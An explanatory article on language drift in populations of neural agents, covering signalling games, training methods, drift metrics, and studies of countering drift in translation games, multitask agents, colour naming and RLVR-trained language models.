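# Language drift in populations of neural agents, and whether learning that slows with age keeps a shared code stable

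## How agents learn a shared code and how its drift is measured

Language drift in populations of neural agents is the gradual change of the codes that artificial neural networks use to communicate. An agent here is a learning program, usually a neural network, which is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that training changes a little at a time. Researchers have these agents play cooperative games in which one agent must send information to another. Over many rounds, the agents settle on a shared code, a mapping between messages and meanings that the population has in common. The study of these codes is called emergent communication, and researchers use it to test ideas about how human languages arise and to build machines that can coordinate.

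A shared code tends to change during training, and it changes faster under turnover, when newcomers who do not know it replace existing members. Human communities also lose old speakers and gain new ones, yet grandparents and grandchildren usually understand each other. One proposed explanation is that children learn fast and adults slowly, so adults give children a steady target. Verhoef and de Boer tested this idea in 2011 on simulated vowel systems, and Dziewoński (2025) tested it on neural networks in *Emergent Communication in Aging Populations*, a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University. Judging these tests requires knowing how the games work, how training changes an agent, and what each measure of drift detects.

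### The games

The philosopher David Lewis devised the signalling game to explain how signals can acquire meaning by convention alone. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) sets out the basic version, with equal numbers of states of the world, signals and acts. Nature picks a state. The sender sees the state and sends a signal; the receiver sees only the signal and picks an act. Exactly one act is right for each state, and both players get a payoff of 1 if the receiver picks it and 0 otherwise. A signalling system is a pair of strategies that earns the full payoff in every state. Lewis assumed rational players with common knowledge of their situation. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* recounts how Skyrms later replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning, so that the players need not reason about each other.

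Agents do not always learn a shared code. If the sender sends the same signal in every state, the receiver has no reason to pay attention to it, and if the receiver ignores it, the sender has no reason to change. Skyrms describes these outcomes, called pooling equilibria, and also partial ones in which one signal covers two states.

Neural-network researchers mostly play a version called the referential game. One round runs as follows:

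1. The program draws a target object at random, for example a red square. Each object is a list of attribute values, such as a colour and a shape.
2. The program draws some other objects, the distractors, and shuffles them with the target into a set of candidates.
3. The speaker receives the target and produces a message, a sequence of symbols from a fixed vocabulary.
4. The listener receives the message and the candidates, computes a score for each candidate, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The function that does this conversion is the softmax.
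5. The round succeeds if the target has the highest probability.

A listener that guesses among six candidates is right one time in six, so accuracy figures mean little without the number of candidates.

In the reconstruction game, the listener has no candidates to choose from and must produce the object's attributes from the message alone. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022) use this version in *On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication* and regard it as inherently similar to the referential game. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) note in *Emergent Language*, a survey of 181 publications, that early work often used the two names interchangeably. But the games place different demands on the message. If the target is red and every distractor is blue, the message "red" is enough to win a referential round, while a reconstruction round also requires the shape.

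In a population version of either game, the program pairs a random speaker with a random listener at each step. In some experiments, each agent only speaks or only listens. In others, each agent can do both, often with separate parameters for each role, so it may not understand its own messages.

### How training changes the agents

The listener's training is ordinary supervised learning, because the program knows which candidate was the target. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss:

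L = −log P(x | m, C)

Here P(x | m, C) is the probability that the listener gives to the target x, given the message m and the candidates C. With six candidates an untrained listener gives the target about 1/6, a loss of 1.79. At a probability of one half the loss is 0.69, and at 0.99 it is 0.01. After each batch of rounds the program computes the gradient, which records how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss:

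new θ = old θ − η × gradient of L

The parameters are θ, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. It is typically small. *Emergent Communication* (2022) gives 0.0005 for the speaker and 0.001 for the listener. With a high learning rate, a few rounds can overwrite what many earlier rounds built up, while with a very low one the agent barely changes. The learning rate is therefore the obvious way to vary plasticity, meaning how strongly an agent changes in response to each interaction.

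The speaker is harder to train because its messages consist of discrete symbols. A slight change to its parameters usually leaves the chosen symbol, and therefore the listener's loss, unchanged. When the symbol does change, the loss jumps, so there is no useful gradient to guide training. According to *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), there are two main ways around this problem.

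One is policy gradient, which is reinforcement learning proper. The speaker draws a message at random from its own probabilities, the listener responds, and the program makes that message more or less likely depending on the reward r:

change in θ = η × (r − b) × gradient of log π(m | x)

π(m | x) is the speaker's probability of sending m for object x, and b is a baseline such as the average recent reward. If agents have been winning 70% of rounds, a win (r = 1) pushes the message's probability up with weight 0.3 and a loss (r = 0) pushes it down with weight 0.7. The basic algorithm is called REINFORCE. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) used this all-or-nothing reward for both agents. Rita and colleagues reward the speaker with the listener's log-probability of the right answer, as does the more recent *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025),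 a study of colour words, so a near miss counts for more than a confident error. Either way the speaker gets one number for a whole message, with no indication of which symbol helped, and the resulting gradients are noisy.

The other way is the Gumbel-softmax. During training the speaker sends a blend of symbols instead of a single one, with most of the weight usually on one of them. A blend can change smoothly, so the gradient of the listener's loss passes back through the message into the speaker's parameters. In the notation of *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models* (2025), the weight on symbol i is:

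yᵢ = softmax((log πᵢ + gᵢ) / τ)

πᵢ is the speaker's probability for the symbol, gᵢ is random noise, and τ is the temperature. Suppose a speaker gives three symbols probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the noise comes out as 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3, which lifts the second symbol to the top. At a temperature of 0.5 the second symbol carries 77% of the weight. At a temperature of 5 it carries 41%, with 36% and 23% on the other two.

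A high temperature generally makes a speaker's output more random and a low one makes it more regular, but the effect depends on how the program samples symbols, which matters in experiments that vary the temperature. If the program divides the symbols' scores by the temperature before drawing one, a high temperature makes the speaker pick unlikely symbols more often. The Gumbel-softmax adds noise before dividing, so the temperature changes how blurred the output is but not which symbol ranks highest. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016), which introduced the method, reports that low temperatures give nearly discrete messages but gradients that vary a lot, while high temperatures give more blurred messages and steadier gradients.

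In a common refinement, the speaker sends only the symbol with the largest weight in the blend, and the blend itself is used only to compute the gradient. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (2020) and *Structural Inductive Biases in Emergent Communication* (2020) both do this. At test time, the speaker usually sends its most probable symbol, without the noise.

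Many papers in this literature describe their training as reinforcement learning but use Gumbel-softmax. Brandizzi (2023), in *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, classes both policy-gradient and Gumbel-softmax training as reinforcement learning. Dziewoński also introduces the field as reinforcement learning and then trains by Gumbel-softmax. A policy-gradient speaker learns only how well its message worked, whereas a Gumbel-softmax speaker receives, for every symbol, the direction of change that would have helped that particular listener. Human speakers have no such information about their listeners, so Brandizzi doubts how far Gumbel-softmax training can inform theories of human language. Below, "reward" covers both methods, since in both the agents improve only by communicating successfully.

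### Why success does not fix the code

Neither method favours one code over another that works equally well. With n objects and n signals, there are n! one-to-one codes, because the first object can take any of the n signals, the second any of the remaining n − 1, and so on. All of these codes earn full reward. There are 6 of them for three objects and 3,628,800 for ten.

Take three objects and three signals, and let the founders of a population call the circle *a*, the square *b* and the triangle *c*. Suppose that a later generation has swapped the first two words. Within each generation every round succeeds. When a founder speaks to a later listener, *a* makes the listener pick the square and *b* the circle, and only *c* still works. Each generation scores 100% internally and one in three across generations. The six possible codes compare with the founders' as follows:

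| Word for circle, square, triangle | Success within the generation | Success with the founders |
|---|---|---|
| *a, b, c* | 100% | 100% |
| *b, a, c* | 100% | 33% |
| *c, b, a* | 100% | 33% |
| *a, c, b* | 100% | 33% |
| *b, c, a* | 100% | 0% |
| *c, a, b* | 100% | 0% |

The last column averages 33%, the same score a listener would get by guessing. The two are equal for any n when every object is a candidate, because two codes that formed independently agree on one object on average. So the generation that swapped two words and kept the third scores the same as an average generation with no connection to the founders.

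Reward does protect an established code against lone deviants, but this protection weakens when there are spare signals. Skyrms points out that a signalling system is strict, meaning that any player who deviates alone does worse. For example, a speaker who starts calling the circle *b* while everyone else says *a* loses rounds. But suppose there is a fourth signal, *d*, that nobody uses. Listeners can start to take *d* as "circle" without losing a round, since nobody sends it, and speakers can then safely move from *a* to *d*. Now *a* is free, so listeners can come to take it as "square" and speakers can follow. That frees *b*, and the circle can move from *d* to *b* in the same way. The circle and the square have then swapped words without a failed round. Real experiments have many spare messages. Rita and colleagues' main game has 256 objects, while its 20 symbols and messages of length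 ten allow at least hundreds of billions of messages. The fact that a code can change this way doesn't show that it will during training.

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, describe a case in which training provably abandons the original meanings. Their game has two observations, two actions and two messages, "push red" and "push blue". The payoff depends on the observation and the action but not on the message, so the code that matches English and its inverse are equally good. Each agent has one parameter, its probability of using or reading a message in the English sense. Each parameter changes at a rate equal to the other agent's parameter minus one half. If the two starting values add up to less than one, the pair ends at the inverted code. For example, a listener that starts at 0.6, on the English side, ends up reading every message backwards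 if its speaker starts at 0.3. Jacob and colleagues stress that these agents are about as simple as possible, but the result shows that a partner who does not share the code can cause one who does to abandon it.

A newcomer is such a partner. It starts with random parameters, and while it learns from the veterans, their updates also adjust them to the newcomer. Researchers call this mutual adjustment between particular partners co-adaptation. How far each side moves depends on the learning rates, so veterans that learn slowly might keep a code stable.

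### Measuring agreement, drift and structure

Accuracy inside a population cannot show drift, as the table makes plain, so researchers compare the messages themselves. Language similarity is the average agreement between the messages that different agents produce for the same object. It rests on edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one message into another. In Dziewoński's version:

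language similarity = 1 − average of [edit distance(mᵢ, mⱼ) / length of the longer message]

The average runs over all pairs of agents i and j and all test objects. For example, the messages "4 7 7 2" and "4 7 2" differ by one deletion, and the longer has four symbols, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

Similarity alone does not show whether a code works. If every agent sends the same message for every object, similarity is a perfect 1, but the listeners can only guess which object is meant. Agents can also communicate well at lower similarity, because listeners can learn several ways of saying the same thing. In Dziewoński's populations without turnover, agents won more than 97% of rounds at similarities of only 0.70 to 0.83. Edit distance also counts every symbol equally, although one symbol may carry the colour and another nothing. Figures from different papers are not directly comparable,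 because definitions vary. Rita and colleagues call their version synchronization and compute it on randomly drawn messages, while *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) compares messages token by token. Peters and colleagues describe Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of messages that two agents share by the number that at least one of them uses.

Similarity measures only how alike agents are when they speak. Dziewoński summarises work in which Graesser and colleagues trained pairs of agents that communicated well with each other but failed when each was paired with itself. Each agent had its own way of speaking and had learned to understand its partner's. *From Grunts to Lexicons* checks for this by using copies of one network as both speaker and listener.

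For drift over time, Dziewoński's thesis supplies cross-generational accuracy, the success rate when agents of one generation communicate with agents of another. A generation here is one complete replacement of the population, counted by order of birth, so that successive generations overlap in time. The program stores the founders' parameters and later pairs the founders with generation t in both directions:

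cross-generational accuracy = ½ × (accuracy of founders speaking to generation t + accuracy of generation t speaking to founders)

The measure is a form of what Peters and colleagues call cross-play, a test with partners that never trained together. It shows whether old and young agents can still understand each other, which is what matters most. A low score may mean that the code has changed or that the newcomers never learned any code properly, and only the accuracy within the later generation can distinguish these cases. A score above chance is also ambiguous, since Dziewoński notes that independent codes may partly coincide because the task favours certain solutions. Averaging hides one-sided failures, as 90% in one direction and 30% in the other give 60%. The thesis therefore adds cross-generational similarity, which applies the edit-distance formula to founders' and later agents' messages.

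Both measures can also compare each generation with the one just before it, which gives the speed of drift. Small changes add up over generations. If each generation kept 90% of its predecessor's words and no lost word came back, the fifth generation would share about 66% of its words with the founders.

The remaining measures concern compositionality, the property that parts of a message stand for parts of the meaning. The standard one is topographic similarity:

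topographic similarity = Spearman correlation between (distances between objects) and (distances between their messages)

A Spearman correlation compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1. The distance between two objects is the number or share of attributes on which they differ, and the distance between messages is again edit distance. Consider four objects, a red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square. With the messages 11, 12, 21 and 22, the first symbol gives the colour and the second the shape, and topographic similarity is 1. With 11, 22, 12 and 21 it is −0.5, although this code also gives each object a distinct message. Trained agents can likewise succeed with little of this structure. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* reports 92% to 98.5% success in training with topographic similarities between 0.13 and 0.26.

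The low score of −0.5 is a little misleading, because the first symbol in that code always gives the shape. Positional disentanglement detects this regularity. For each position in the message, it takes the information that the symbol carries about its best-matching attribute, subtracts the information about the second-best, and divides by the symbol's entropy, which measures how much the symbol varies. The scrambled code scores 1 on its first position and 0 on its second, or 0.5 overall. A related measure, bag-of-symbols disentanglement, counts symbols regardless of position, so it suits codes with free word order. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) reports separate measures for synonyms, words with several meanings and freedom of word order, because topographic similarity does not account for such variation.

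None of these structural measures can detect drift. If a later generation swaps the symbols for red and blue in the orderly code above, topographic similarity stays at 1 in both generations, but every message between them names the wrong colour.

### Drift from what?

Drift is movement away from a reference point, and the literature uses two. In most work, agents first learn a human language from examples and then train on a game, and drift means departure from that language. Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three forms of this drift, which are broken grammar, words that change their meaning, and private interpretations that a speaker and listener develop as they adapt to each other and that a human would not share. The usual measures, listed by Brandizzi, include BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a message shares with a human reference text, and negative log-likelihood, which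 is high when a language model trained on human text assigns a message a low probability.

When agents invent their own code, drift is measured as change from the code of the first generation. A code that resembles no human language may still pass unchanged from one generation to the next. BLEU and language models can't measure drift in an invented code, because it has no speakers or texts outside the experiment. The experimenter therefore has to save copies of the first-generation agents before replacing any of them, so that later agents can be compared with them.

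## Agents taught a human language that drift from it under reward

When researchers train a network on human text and then reward it only for completing a task, its messages tend to stop being human language. By 2017 this had happened to networks that negotiated in English. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) built a game in which each message has a known correct form, so they could measure the drift at every stage.

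### The translation game

The game has two agents, both small recurrent networks for translation. Agent A reads a French sentence and writes an English one, and Agent B sees only the English and writes German. Lee and colleagues first trained each agent separately on human translations of TED talks, so A began the game with passable English. They then trained the pair together on the French and German captions of 30,000 photographs. B learned by supervised learning to give the correct German sentence a high probability, and A received the logarithm of that probability as its reward. The researchers kept the English captions of the same photographs for testing, so nothing in the joint training required A's messages to remain English.

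A's English drifted away from human English. On the BLEU scale, where 100 is a perfect match with the human reference, it fell from 27.18 to 12.38, while B's German rose from 16.30 to 24.51. Most of the gain in German did not depend on the drift. When Lee and colleagues froze A and trained only B, the German reached 22.37 with the English unchanged, so letting A drift added about two points.

For a picture of an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, A wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five times. A left out the word "man", yet B correctly wrote "mann". A repeated words because it gained nothing by ending a sentence, so the researchers had to cap each message at the length of the French original. In one run, A used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test captions that mention a child, although nothing in the training data links the two words.

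To counter the drift, Lee and colleagues added two terms to A's reward. The first is the log-probability that a language model gives to the message, which favours plausible English. But a plausible sentence can still carry the wrong meaning. For example, two agents could agree that a sentence about democracy stands for two elephants and a lion. The second term therefore comes from a network that matches captions with images, and it favours messages that fit the photograph.

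| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| A frozen, B trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task reward and images | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task reward and language model | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Task reward, language model and images | 26.24 | 27.86 |

The language model in these rows was trained on image captions, the kind of text A was supposed to write. With a language model trained on Wikipedia articles instead, the English score recovered only to 21.63, or to 23.65 when the images were added. A language model can also introduce its own bias. Agents trained with one but without the images overused quotation marks, which are rare in captions but common in the text that language models learn from.

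The constraints improved the German as well as the English, so the agents did not need to drift to perform well in this game. This matters for a theorem discussed below.

### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

A year later, *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguished three kinds of drift, two of which occurred in the translation game. Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency, as in the repeated "table". Semantic drift is a change in what words mean, as with "punk".

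Pragmatic drift, in which agents come to interpret messages differently from humans, can leave grammar and word meanings intact. In the game that Lazaridou and colleagues used, a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes, and a listener must pick the right one. Suppose both scenes show a girl by a fire and only one also shows a bear. If the agents have come to mention the fire whenever there is a bear, the listener will pick the scene with the bear when it receives "the girl sits by a fire". The sentence is grammatical and true, but it fits both scenes, so a human could not tell which one the speaker meant.

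A language model can detect structural drift, and a network that matches captions with images can detect semantic drift. Detecting pragmatic drift requires pairing the speaker with a listener that did not train with it.

Lazaridou and colleagues proposed a way to keep the reward from damaging the language. They trained a network to caption images and froze it. In each round it produced 20 candidate captions, and the reward trained only a separate component that chose among them. Of the methods they compared, this one communicated best with human listeners. But pragmatic drift is still possible, since a listener that learns alongside the speaker can come to treat the choice of caption as a private signal. They also tried a frozen listener, the extreme case of a partner that learns slowly. They had trained it beforehand on human-written captions and expected less drift because that training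 tied it to human language.

### Seeded iterated learning

Language models and image matchers have to come from somewhere, and a new task may not supply them. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, looked for a method that needs neither. They borrowed from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. Their procedure starts from a speaker and listener that already know the human language, called the students, and repeats a cycle:

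1. Copy both students. The copies are the teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task reward for a fixed number of steps. Their language begins to drift.
3. Have the teacher speaker produce messages for many inputs, always choosing its most probable words.
4. Train the student speaker to imitate these messages for a small number of steps.
5. Freeze the student speaker for the moment and train the student listener on the task, so that it can follow the speaker's new habits.
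6. Discard the teachers and return to step 1.

In the translation game, a cycle has 4,000 steps of reward training and only 200 of imitation. The short imitation phase is meant to let the student learn what is regular in the teacher's messages without picking up the quirks. Lu and colleagues found some support for this, because in most cycles a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's. In a smaller game with artificial words, imitation kept interrupting the learning of the task if the reward phase was too short, and the teacher drifted before the student copied it if the phase was too long.

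The table below shows the results in the translation game. Supervised self-play is an older method that trains on the task and on human examples at the same time. The last column shows how improbable the English is, on average, under a language model, so lower is better.

| Method | English BLEU | German BLEU | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 29.39 | 15.68 | 2.49 |
| Task reward only | 14.50 | 27.11 | 5.33 |
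| Supervised self-play | 29.73 | 27.35 | 2.59 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.40 | 28.29 | 2.15 |

Seeded iterated learning kept the English intact and produced the best German. When Lu and colleagues stopped using this method after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued training with the task reward alone, the English score immediately began to fall sharply, while the German continued to improve. The reward thus makes the language drift from English throughout training, not only at an early stage.

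Twenty-two people also compared pairs of English captions. When they could see the French, they preferred captions from seeded iterated learning to those from reward-only training 88% of the time. Seeded iterated learning's lead over supervised self-play was too small to be conclusive.

Lu and colleagues took each score at the point where a run's German was best, which leaves out anything that goes wrong later. A follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), reported that the English in supervised self-play suddenly collapses after about 150,000 steps, and that giving the human examples more weight only delays this. Early in training, the gradient from the task and the gradient from the human examples are unrelated on average, but around the time of the collapse they start to point in opposite directions. Lu, Singhal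 and colleagues suspect that this conflict triggers the collapse but do not know how.

Seeded iterated learning has a different weakness. Its students see no human text after the start, and they come to give real human translations a low probability, even though their own output looks like good English. The supervised variant adds human examples to the teacher's training in step 2, while the student still imitates the teacher. It avoided the late collapse, ended with the best English of all the methods, and partly corrected the poor fit to human text. Mixing human examples into the student's training instead was unstable.

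Each student in this procedure starts from the parameters of the one before, so the students are not newcomers like those in a population with turnover. Lu and colleagues chose this design because mathematical work on iterated learning had found that chains of learners who start from scratch end up with a language that does not depend on the original one.

### One listener with several tasks

Jacob and colleagues found another safeguard in 2021, which is to make one listener serve several speakers with different tasks. To their two-message game, in which a bad speaker can make a listener read every message backwards, they added a second speaker whose task reverses the correct actions: a triangle calls for the red button in one task and for the blue button in the other. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the speakers' probabilities of saying "push red" on seeing a triangle. Up to a constant factor, the listener's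 tendency to read messages in the English sense now changes at the rate

(θ₁ − ½) − (θ₂ − ½) = θ₁ − θ₂

If the speakers start out alike, this is zero, so poor initial behaviour by the speakers cannot move the listener away from English. As long as the listener leans towards English, its responses lead to the first speaker being rewarded for saying "push red" and the second for saying "push blue". θ₁ rises, θ₂ falls, and the listener moves further towards English. Jacob and colleagues proved that drift never occurs under these conditions, but only for agents with a single parameter each.

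Jacob and colleagues then tested the idea with neural networks in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which an instructor picks from 500 human-written instructions and an executor controls the army. The networks first learned from human games and then trained on wins and losses alone. One executor trained on the original rules, and another trained on three versions of the rules, with a different instructor for each. To test for drift, they paired each executor with an instructor trained only to imitate humans. The executor trained on the original rules won 48.4% of these games, and the one trained on three versions won 60.7%.

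These win rates are weak evidence about drift, because the multitask executor was also the better player with its own instructor, winning 76.5% of games compared with 65.7% for the single-task executor. Changing instructors lowered the multitask executor's win rate by 16 points and the single-task executor's by 17. A more direct check was to tell each executor to build a particular unit and record what it built. The probabilities of building the wrong unit, summed over all unit types, were 2.98 for the single-task executor and 1.98 for the multitask one. Multitask training therefore reduced drift by about a third in the real game, whereas it had eliminated drift in the simple one. The drift was also systematic. "Swordman" shifted towards "spearman", probably because spearmen are slightly stronger under the original rules, so an executor that built them by mistake tended to win.

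### Colour words

This early work mostly treated drift as a fault to prevent. *NeLLCom-Lex*, from 2025, instead uses it to study how word meanings change. The speaker agent sees a target colour and two others, and names the target with one word. It first learns from about 12,400 rounds in which English speakers named colours for each other, then trains with a listener on communicative success alone.

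To measure drift, the researchers took each word an agent uses, such as "green", and measured the distance between the average shade the agent calls "green" and the average shade humans call "green". They then averaged the distances for all the agent's words, using a colour space where black and white lie 100 units apart. For speakers that could see all three colours, the average distance was 20.3 before reward training and 47.3 after. When all three colours were greens, a human called one of them "sage". Two agents called that shade "olive" before reward training, but afterwards one called it "purple" and the other "gray".

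Over the same training, the agents' vocabulary grew from about 13 colour words to 35, closer to the 49 that humans used. The reward encouraged agents to make finer distinctions but did not tie the words for those distinctions to their English meanings. The added words may explain part of the rise in drift, since the average counts rare words as much as common ones like "green".

### Language models rewarded for correct answers

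Large language models now go through the same two stages on a far larger scale. Developers train them on human text and then often apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In its simplest form, a program checks the model's final answer to a problem, such as one in mathematics, and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model writes out its reasoning before the answer, but the reward does not depend on how that reasoning reads. The same network writes the reasoning and reads it back, so the listener is always perfectly adapted to the speaker.

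Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study whether such training causes drift. They define a model's drift as its average divergence from human language:

drift = average over prompts x of KL(human(· | x) ‖ model(· | x))

Both distributions cover the whole output, reasoning and answer together. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, takes everything that humans might write in response to x and averages the logarithm of how much more probable it is for humans than for the model. It is zero if the model writes exactly as humans do. It becomes infinite if there is anything that humans might write and the model never would. Nobody can compute the human distribution, so the definition is a tool for proofs and not for measurement. Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems about it:

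1. With a reward for correct answers alone, there is no limit to how far a model can drift without its reward ever falling.
2. With supervised training on a fixed set of examples, there is a finite limit, provided that the model's fit to the examples never gets worse.
3. Whatever limit one places on drift, a looser limit allows a higher expected reward.

The proof of the first theorem uses a model that always gives the best answer but precedes it with the reasoning that a human would be least likely to write. Blending more of this model into the original one never lowers the reward, while the drift grows without bound. This shows that the reward permits drift, but not that training will produce it. Sullivan and Koller make the same point and cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model. They hypothesize that drift is a by-product of discovering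 new behaviour. If so, a model that can already solve a task only has to become more reliable, which doesn't require its language to change.

They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, with three small models: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained each model in five separate runs with rewards and five with supervised learning on written solutions. To estimate drift, they cut off each piece of reasoning at ten different points and gave the fragments, without the question, to three other language models. The more often these models predicted the answer that the trained model went on to give, the more legible the reasoning was. A second test used the other runs of the same model, with the same kind of training, to make the predictions.

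The legibility rows in the table show the area between the two methods' curves. A negative number means reasoning was less legible after reward training than after supervised training.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after reward training | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to other models | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility between runs of the same model | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

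The pattern was the same when Sullivan and Koller compared versions of similar accuracy. The reward-trained Llama and Gemma runs were harder to follow, both for outsiders and for each other. Five runs that started from the same network and trained on the same problems had diverged. This resembles two populations that begin with one language and stop understanding each other, although here the loss is partial. The comparison favors supervised runs, because they all imitate the same written solutions.

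The drift was mild. In a problem about a groomer who charges $100 before a 30% discount, a reward-trained Llama model wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100" but still reached the correct answer of $70.

Qwen, the only model that could already solve many of the problems, showed no such loss. Sullivan and Koller estimate that about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. This fits their hypothesis, but the comparison includes only one such model, which also differs from the others in size and original training, and it uses a single set of problems.

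### Does a higher reward require more drift?

Sullivan and Koller conclude from the third theorem that developers must accept increasing drift if they want to keep improving models by this kind of training. The theorem is correct, but its proof does not require the model's language to become strange. The policy with the highest expected reward always gives the answer most likely to be correct. Because humans sometimes give wrong answers, they produce some outputs that this policy never does. Its drift is therefore infinite by definition, even if all its reasoning is in flawless English.

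A small calculation shows how little this may mean in practice. Suppose that people solve a problem correctly 80% of the time, and that a model does so with probability q. Suppose also that its correct solutions are worded just like people's correct solutions, and its mistakes just like their mistakes. Its drift is then

0.8 × log(0.8 / q) + 0.2 × log(0.2 / (1 − q))

| Model's accuracy q | Drift |
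|---|---|
| 80% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.43 |
| 99.9% | 0.88 |
| 99.99% | 1.34 |

Each tenfold reduction in errors adds about 0.46 to the drift, so it has no upper limit as q approaches 100%, even though a human could follow every line this model writes.

Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They consider a task so hard that humans mostly fail at it. If a model's reasoning stays like human reasoning but its answers become correct, they argue, then faulty reasoning now leads to correct answers, so the words must have changed meaning. But the model could instead be writing the way the few successful humans do. Their own assumptions guarantee that such solutions exist, since those assumptions give every possible output some probability in human language.

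Sullivan and Koller also acknowledge that they do not establish how much drift is needed to reach a practically acceptable reward, and that for some tasks it is probably very little. They did not test the third theorem experimentally, but cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, as supporting evidence. Penalising the mixture made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance. By contrast, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a case in which rewarding a small model for accuracy alone reduced its language consistency to zero, and adding a reward for consistency corrected this without lowering accuracy. Both cases are weak evidence about drift, since Sullivan and Koller themselves doubt that mixing languages counts as drift, given that bilingual people do it too.

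*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) is more relevant. It measures whether a model's reasoning leads an outside checker to the same answer. Rewarding answers alone did not ensure this, but when supervised training came first, the reasoning became easier to verify during the reward training that followed. In the translation game, too, Lee and colleagues got both better English and better German by constraining the messages. How much a limit on drift reduces task performance therefore depends on the task and the training, and the third theorem does not specify the amount.

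## Why the languages that agents invent are unlike human ones

Agents that start with random parameters have no human language to drift from, so they must invent a code. Experiments from 2019 and 2020 found that such codes can work almost perfectly and still differ from human languages in basic ways. Common meanings got the longest messages, codes could describe new objects without having separate words for the objects' parts, and agents that understood a partner's messages could fail to understand their own. Researchers have since traced much of this to the design of the games, and some of the differences disappear when the design changes.

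### Long messages for common meanings

In human languages, frequent words tend to be short. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf called this the law of abbreviation and took it as a sign that speakers save effort. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni et al.) tested whether neural agents follow the law. A speaker agent had to name 1,000 objects, the most common of which came up in 13% of rounds and the rarest a thousand times less often. In the version closest to human writing, messages could run to 30 symbols, drawn from an alphabet of 40 that included an end marker. Two symbols and the end marker would have been enough to name every object, since the other 39 symbols form 39 × 39 = 1,521 pairs.

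The agents identified more than 99% of the objects, but their messages were nearly as long as the rules allowed. The table gives average lengths, weighted by how often each object or word occurs. The figures for English and Arabic cover the 1,000 most frequent words.

| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.29 |
| Arabic | 3.14 |
| English | 3.68 |
| Agents that pay for length | 7.22 |
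| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Agents that pay nothing for length | 29.40 |

The most common objects got the longest messages, the reverse of Zipf's law. Many messages repeated the same symbol over and over.

To find the cause, the researchers looked at networks before any training. Untrained speakers had no preference for long messages; their message lengths matched those of random typing. Untrained listeners, however, responded more distinctly to the long messages of trained speakers than to random typing or English words. Long messages were easier for listeners to tell apart, and speakers were not penalized for length. In a laboratory experiment that the paper cites, people also preferred longer messages when these took no extra effort.

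The researchers then added a cost:

new loss = old loss + α × length of the message

With the length penalty α set to 0.5, common objects got shorter messages than rare ones, which is Zipf's pattern in human languages. But the messages were still about twice as long as English words, and fewer runs succeeded. With a large enough α, the agents never learned to communicate at all. The experimenter also has to choose α by hand.

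### New objects without a compositional code

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) showed in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* that agents' success on new combinations of attributes does not imply that their code is compositional. Some researchers had taken such success as evidence of a compositional code because a person who knows the words "blue" and "circle" can describe a blue circle without having seen one before. In the study, objects had two to four attributes with up to 100 values each, and the listener had to reconstruct every attribute. The researchers kept 10% of the combinations out of training for testing.

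If the training objects were varied enough, agents described new combinations almost perfectly. Yet codes that did better on new combinations were not more compositional. Chaabouni and colleagues checked for a correlation in 141 versions of the game, using three measures of compositionality, and found a significant one in only four. Chance alone could produce about that many at the 1% threshold they used. In one version, codes that were more than 98% accurate on new combinations had topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64.

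In one of these codes, for example, three-symbol messages described objects with two attributes. The third symbol usually gave the first attribute and the second symbol usually gave the second, but some of these symbols were ambiguous without the first symbol. When the researchers shuffled the first symbols among the messages, the listener got both attributes right only 61% of the time. Human words also depend on context to resolve ambiguity, so in this respect the code differs from human language only in degree.

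Compositional structure is usually enough for agents to generalize, though they can also generalize without it. Of the codes that scored above 0.5 on positional disentanglement, 90% were more than 80% accurate on new combinations. Compositional codes were also easier for new listeners to learn. When Chaabouni and colleagues froze a speaker and trained new listeners on its messages, compositionality correlated with learning speed at 0.87 for listeners built like the original one and at 0.35 for listeners of a different design.

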